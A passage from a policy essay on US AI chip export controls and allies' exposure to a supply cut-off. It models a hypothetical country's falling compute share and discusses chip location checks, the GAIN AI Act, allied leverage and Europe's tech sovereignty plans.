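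Malaysian cloud companies are in a similar position under the American rule of November 2026. Malaysia can check its data centres more carefully and perhaps earn an exemption, but it cannot settle the rivalry between Washington and Beijing that led to the rule. The American case for a restriction is stronger in one respect, because chips sold to Malaysia may end up serving Chinese companies, whereas dysprosium sold to a German factory did nothing to raise American tariffs.

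## What a cut-off would do and what restrains suppliers

No supplier is publicly known to have stopped all AI chip sales to a friendly country. The effects of such a cut-off are still fairly easy to estimate, because chips already delivered would keep running and the country would mainly lose future growth in computing capacity.

### How fast a country would fall behind

Suppose that the invented state of Norland has 2% of the world's AI computing power on the day the United States cuts it off. If Norland gets no more chips and the rest of the world keeps buying, its share shrinks like this:

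share after t years = starting share ÷ (annual growth factor)^t

The result depends heavily on the growth factor. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and forecasts similar growth in 2026. *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year and forecasts that it will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

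| Annual growth | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Epoch AI, 2025) | 2% | 0.67% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| 2.2-fold (Europe 2031, current) | 2% | 0.91% | 0.41% | 0.19% |
| 1.25-fold (Europe 2031, forecast for 2031) | 2% | 1.60% | 1.28% | 1.02% |

The two estimates of current growth are closer than they appear. Europe 2031 measures capacity in gigawatts of electricity, and newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2025, while their computing capacity roughly quadrupled. At the same ratio, 2.2-fold growth in electrical power would mean about 2.9-fold growth in computing capacity.

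At threefold annual growth, Norland's share would halve about every seven and a half months after a cut-off. If growth slows as Europe 2031 expects, the share would take about three years to halve after a cut-off in 2031.

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so Norland's 2% share was 400,000. After a year without deliveries it would still have 400,000, but it would need 1.2 million to keep its share. The effect might be small in the first few months, because buyers take time to install new chips. Epoch AI thinks that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were in operation. If Norland were typical and its uninstalled chips were already in the country, it could increase its working capacity by between a quarter and two-thirds after the cut-off began.

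A falling share would hurt some users much more than others. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could keep using the chips it has, but a company trying to train a leading model would fall too far behind to compete within a year or so. Both could rent computing power abroad, unless the supplier government blocked that too.

### Wear, spare parts and software

Chips fail, especially when they run hot around the clock. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 8% of them a year. The true figure is probably lower, since a restart fixes many faults. If a fraction f of the chips dies each year, the formula becomes:

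share after t years = starting share × ((1 − f) ÷ annual growth factor)^t

With f at 8% and threefold growth, Norland's share after a year would be 0.61% instead of 0.67%, so wear matters much less than growth. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. If growth stayed threefold, Norland's share would be below 0.01% after five years even if every chip still worked.

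Norland could buy fans and cables almost anywhere, and it could strip dead servers for parts. Repairing the processors would be harder. The United States has imposed a 25% tariff on some imported AI chips since January 2026. It exempts chips that enter the country for repair or replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). But a full cut-off would forbid exporting the repaired chips back to Norland.

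Losing software updates would cause problems more slowly. An H100 keeps working without updates, but security holes would stay open, and after some years new AI programs might need newer versions of Nvidia's software than Norland had. Norland could probably get the updates through a third country, because files are much easier to smuggle than servers.

### Chips that report their location

Chips might be easier to control after delivery if their location had to be verifiable. The American defence bill released on 8 December 2026 includes the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of American and Asian reporting. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on exported AI chips within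 six months of enactment. The negotiated text may differ, and Congress had not passed the defence bill by 9 December.

One proposed method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip puts an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

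If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of that server. This rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, but not Johor. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but cannot make it seem nearer. Like an inspection, the check would help against resale but do little against remote use by Chinese customers.

For friendly buyers, the effect depends on what happens when a chip fails the check. If the exporter only has to tell BIS, officials might be more willing to approve sales to Malaysia. If the chip stops working, the supplier can switch off hardware it has already sold, and the formula above would no longer describe the worst case. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but foreign customers share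 that interest.

### The argument that a supplier would restrict its friends

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how states use this kind of dependence. It explains that businesses tend to build networks with a few very well-connected hubs because hubs are efficient. A state with authority over a hub can then collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Location checks would be an example of the first, and a chip cut-off of the second.

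The argument that a supplier would restrict its allies and partners holds for AI chips only if the supplier can restrict them, gains from doing so, and can bear the losses.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable legal institutions at home. Their two case studies are bank messaging and the internet. In the internet case, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. For chips, it has jurisdiction because American companies design them, and it has the institutions because BIS has the licensing system and the foreign direct product rule.

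Edward Fishman adds in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at only a little over 60%, but other American companies make much of the rest, so the lower figure makes little difference to Norland.

The second premise is weaker for friends than for enemies. Farrell and Newman write mostly about using networks against adversaries, but their article opens with a case that affected allies. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied to foreign companies, and France's finance minister protested that America was not the world's "economic policeman". European companies were caught up in a policy aimed at someone else, rather like Malaysian cloud companies today.

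A supplier can also gain by demanding things in return for access, as the United States did in the Gulf, but only while it keeps selling. Once Norland has lost all its chips and started to organise its economy without them, it has less reason to make concessions. Farrell and Newman's theory therefore implies that a supplier has good reason to attach conditions and make threats, but much less reason to cut a country off completely.

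### Lost sales and Huawei

The third premise is about cost, and the obvious cost is lost revenue. If Norland bought 2% of what Nvidia sells, its purchases would be worth about $1.9 billion a quarter at Nvidia's mid-2026 sales level. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that a shortage of computing power had raised the price of renting AI chips by about 30% that year, so other customers would probably have bought Norland's chips, and Nvidia might have lost almost nothing at first. Lost sales restrain a supplier much more when chips are plentiful.

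The longer-term risk is that Norland may switch to Huawei and stay with it. How far it could switch depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 45,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024, compared with about 830,000 for Nvidia. Norland would need another 800,000 to keep pace in the first year of the cut-off described above. At its 2024 rate, Huawei would have needed more than four years to make that many, even if it had sold none in China. Huawei has expanded since then, but its Chinese customers still want more than it can supply. It could probably supply Norland's government and universities, but it could not replace Nvidia for the whole country.

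Fear of Huawei may restrain Washington more than Huawei's actual output does. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in September 2025 that the country would risk losing the AI race unless American companies sold more widely, especially to allies. Selling more widely was already official policy. In July 2025 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies in the programme can get help from American diplomats and government lenders.

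The programme gives the department that licenses chips a stake in selling them, which should make it harder to refuse a friendly government. But the programme does not exempt anyone from export controls, and the same administration imposed the licence requirements of November 2026. Morgan Lewis notes that a bill called the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act could, despite its name, either ease or tighten the controls.

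### What allies could withhold in return

The American chip industry needs South Korean memory, Taiwanese factories, and Dutch and Japanese tools. Farrell and Newman expect states to need one another's cooperation when a few of them share control of the hubs. American law applies to most of this supply chain, but the factories are in other countries.

Some of these suppliers could hurt the United States faster than others. Nvidia needs several stacks of memory for each new chip, so if South Korea stopped supplying memory, production would fall as soon as inventories ran out. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep printing chips with its existing machines, just as Norland's H100s would keep running. If the Dutch also stopped ASML from servicing those machines, production would suffer sooner.

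A cut-off would seriously harm any of these governments that imposed it. South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, and Taiwan on American weapons. ASML's machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold. Japan's 2019 export controls on South Korea showed how quickly a customer may find other suppliers, although there are none for ASML's most advanced machines. The suppliers' leverage is therefore more useful for deterring American restrictions than for retaliating against them. The Diffusion Rule is weak evidence that this deterrence works, since its quotas exempted all four suppliers, but they also exempted Spain, which has no similar leverage.

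Most countries would depend on others to use such leverage for them. Europe 2031 suggests that Europe could use its place in the supply chain to get more American-made chips. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, lets it restrict exports in response to economic pressure if enough member states agree. But if the EU used ASML as leverage to help Portugal, the Netherlands would bear most of the cost and might reasonably prefer to negotiate.

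Farrell and Newman have become less confident about American power. Farrell's 2025 post on Programmable Mutter, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, summarised their newer argument that the United States must adapt to a world in which other countries have chokepoints too. The main example, China's hold on rare earths, shows that counter-leverage can be real. But China was willing to use its leverage against the United States, and the Netherlands probably isn't willing to do the same.

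### Scarcity and priority for American buyers

A government might also keep chips from a friendly country because its own companies want them, even if it has no dispute with that country and doesn't suspect smuggling. Europe 2031 assumes that the supply chain is already producing close to its maximum, so sending chips to Paris leaves fewer for Texas.

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have written this priority into law. The version the Senate passed on 9 October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill required chipmakers seeking export licences to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. It also barred them from offering foreign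 buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

Descriptions of the bill disagree about whether it covered allies. *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, a Tom's Hardware article on the version that first appeared in the defence bill, described a priority for American buyers over all foreign ones, including those in Britain and the rest of Europe. Banks described the bill as a limit on sales to China and other adversaries. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for an advocacy group that supported the bill, also referred only to "countries of concern". The difference matters more since the November 2026 rule. If the priority had applied to every licence application, as Baker Botts' summary could imply, that rule would have put Thai and Brazilian buyers behind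 American ones.

Critics thought the bill would harm American chipmakers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argued that it would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* focused on the right of first refusal, arguing that it would make any deal worth less to a foreign buyer from the start, because the buyer would know that an American company could take the chips at the last minute. This seems right, especially for data centres, whose owners must arrange land and electricity years before the chips arrive.

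The bill did not become law. The House had left it out of its defence bill, the White House opposed it, and by December 2025 negotiators were expected to drop it from the final text, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Its successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Techkoll also lists in the December 2026 defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the Senate version from July, which would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before approving certain exports to countries of concern, that those exports would not undermine American supply. As described, the Act would not affect sales to allies.

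Scarcity is a fairly weak reason to cut off a small ally. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Taking all of Norland's 2% would increase the American supply by less than 3%. American companies might also have trouble using the extra chips. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in June 2026 that grid capacity, permits and political opposition were increasingly limiting data center construction in the United States.

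The market already favours American buyers without any law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips are in other countries, and the companies rent many of them out. But a Norwegian start-up that wants its own chips has to compete with customers who can order hundreds of thousands at once, so it may wait a long time even if no government has restricted exports.

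### The easing for China in January 2026

The priority for American buyers did become part of export policy, though for sales to China. According to Covington, the January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 requires exporters to show that their sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Banks' office describes these conditions as the core principles of the GAIN AI Act.

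Exporters must also describe the Chinese buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and name any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. These terms resemble some that the United States set for data centres in the Gulf.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would receive 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The January 2026 tariff appears to be the means of collecting it. Covington concluded that the tariff would presumably apply to chips made abroad when they entered the United States for the required laboratory tests. On a chip valued at $30,000, it would be $7,500. Earning money from each sale gives a government a reason to approve sales, even to a rival.

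The United States still gave its friends better access to advanced chips than China in 2026, although it eased a rule for China in January and imposed new ones on Thailand and Brazil in November. A Japanese company can buy B300s without a licence, and a Thai company can apply for them with a reasonable hope of approval. The January rule doesn't cover B300s for China, because their TPP is nearly three times the rule's limit. It also didn't help Chinese-owned companies in third countries. Morgan Lewis points out that an H200 order from a Chinese-owned company in Singapore would still face a presumption of denial, although its parent in Shenzhen could get case-by-case review.

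The rule is better evidence against the idea that Washington withholds chips whenever it can. Washington was prepared to sell fairly powerful chips to its main competitor for money and under conditions, so it is unlikely to refuse Norland the same chips without a specific reason.

China was less keen to buy. In January its government reportedly told companies that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases, such as for research institutes. Beijing seems to have decided that depending on an American supplier was worse than having fewer good chips. Most other countries can't make that choice so easily, because they have no domestic supplier like Huawei.

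### How customers protect themselves

A buyer has several cheaper ways to protect itself than making its own chips. It can order early, own chips instead of renting them, or keep some Chinese equipment, as Malaysia plans to do. Its government can negotiate for guaranteed access, as Singapore's is trying to do. Buying from both the United States and China gives some protection, but it may worry the Americans, who made G42 remove its Huawei equipment before they would trust it with advanced chips.

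The European Commission proposed a larger effort, a "tech sovereignty" package, on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order that stopped foreign use of two Anthropic models. ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026) reports that a second Chips Act would cut red tape for chip factories and support European chipmaking. Other measures would help European cloud and AI companies and triple the continent's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

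The fear behind the package was mostly about services. ABC News reported that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Europeans began to worry about a "kill switch" in American technology, and the Anthropic order then made the worry more concrete. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". That is a fair description of how European companies get their AI models and chips, but it is too gloomy about Europe as a whole, which makes the world's most advanced lithography machines.

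It is too early to judge the package by its results, because the proposals still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that in November members of the Parliament were still arguing for what the cloud and AI law should achieve. Earlier efforts are not encouraging. France's Plan Calcul and India's PARAM did not end either country's demand for American computers. The EU's first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed for 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors warned in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was only 11.7%. Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) estimated that European and British industrial policy would have to close a revenue gap of $2 trillion.

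The target for data centres also looks modest beside the growth of AI. Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growth of 17% to 25% a year, while the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough, because the target covers data centres of all kinds and each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. But Europe 2031, which counts only AI data centres, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Europe has about 5% of world capacity today. If companies build most of what they have announced, European capacity will grow about tenfold by 2031, to almost 21 gigawatts, but Europe will still have only slightly more than 5% of the world total.

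More data centres could make Europe safer from a cut-off, because chips that European companies already own would give Europe months to negotiate before the lack of new deliveries did serious damage. Europe would still depend on American chips, since most of the data centres will presumably use Nvidia's. The second Chips Act could help with the supply of new chips, but only if it leads to European factories that can make advanced AI processors, which would take many years.

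Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise the share to 15% by 2031. Even if Europe had committed to this policy in 2026, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 and 2031. Europe would also have to buy many more American chips to fill that capacity.
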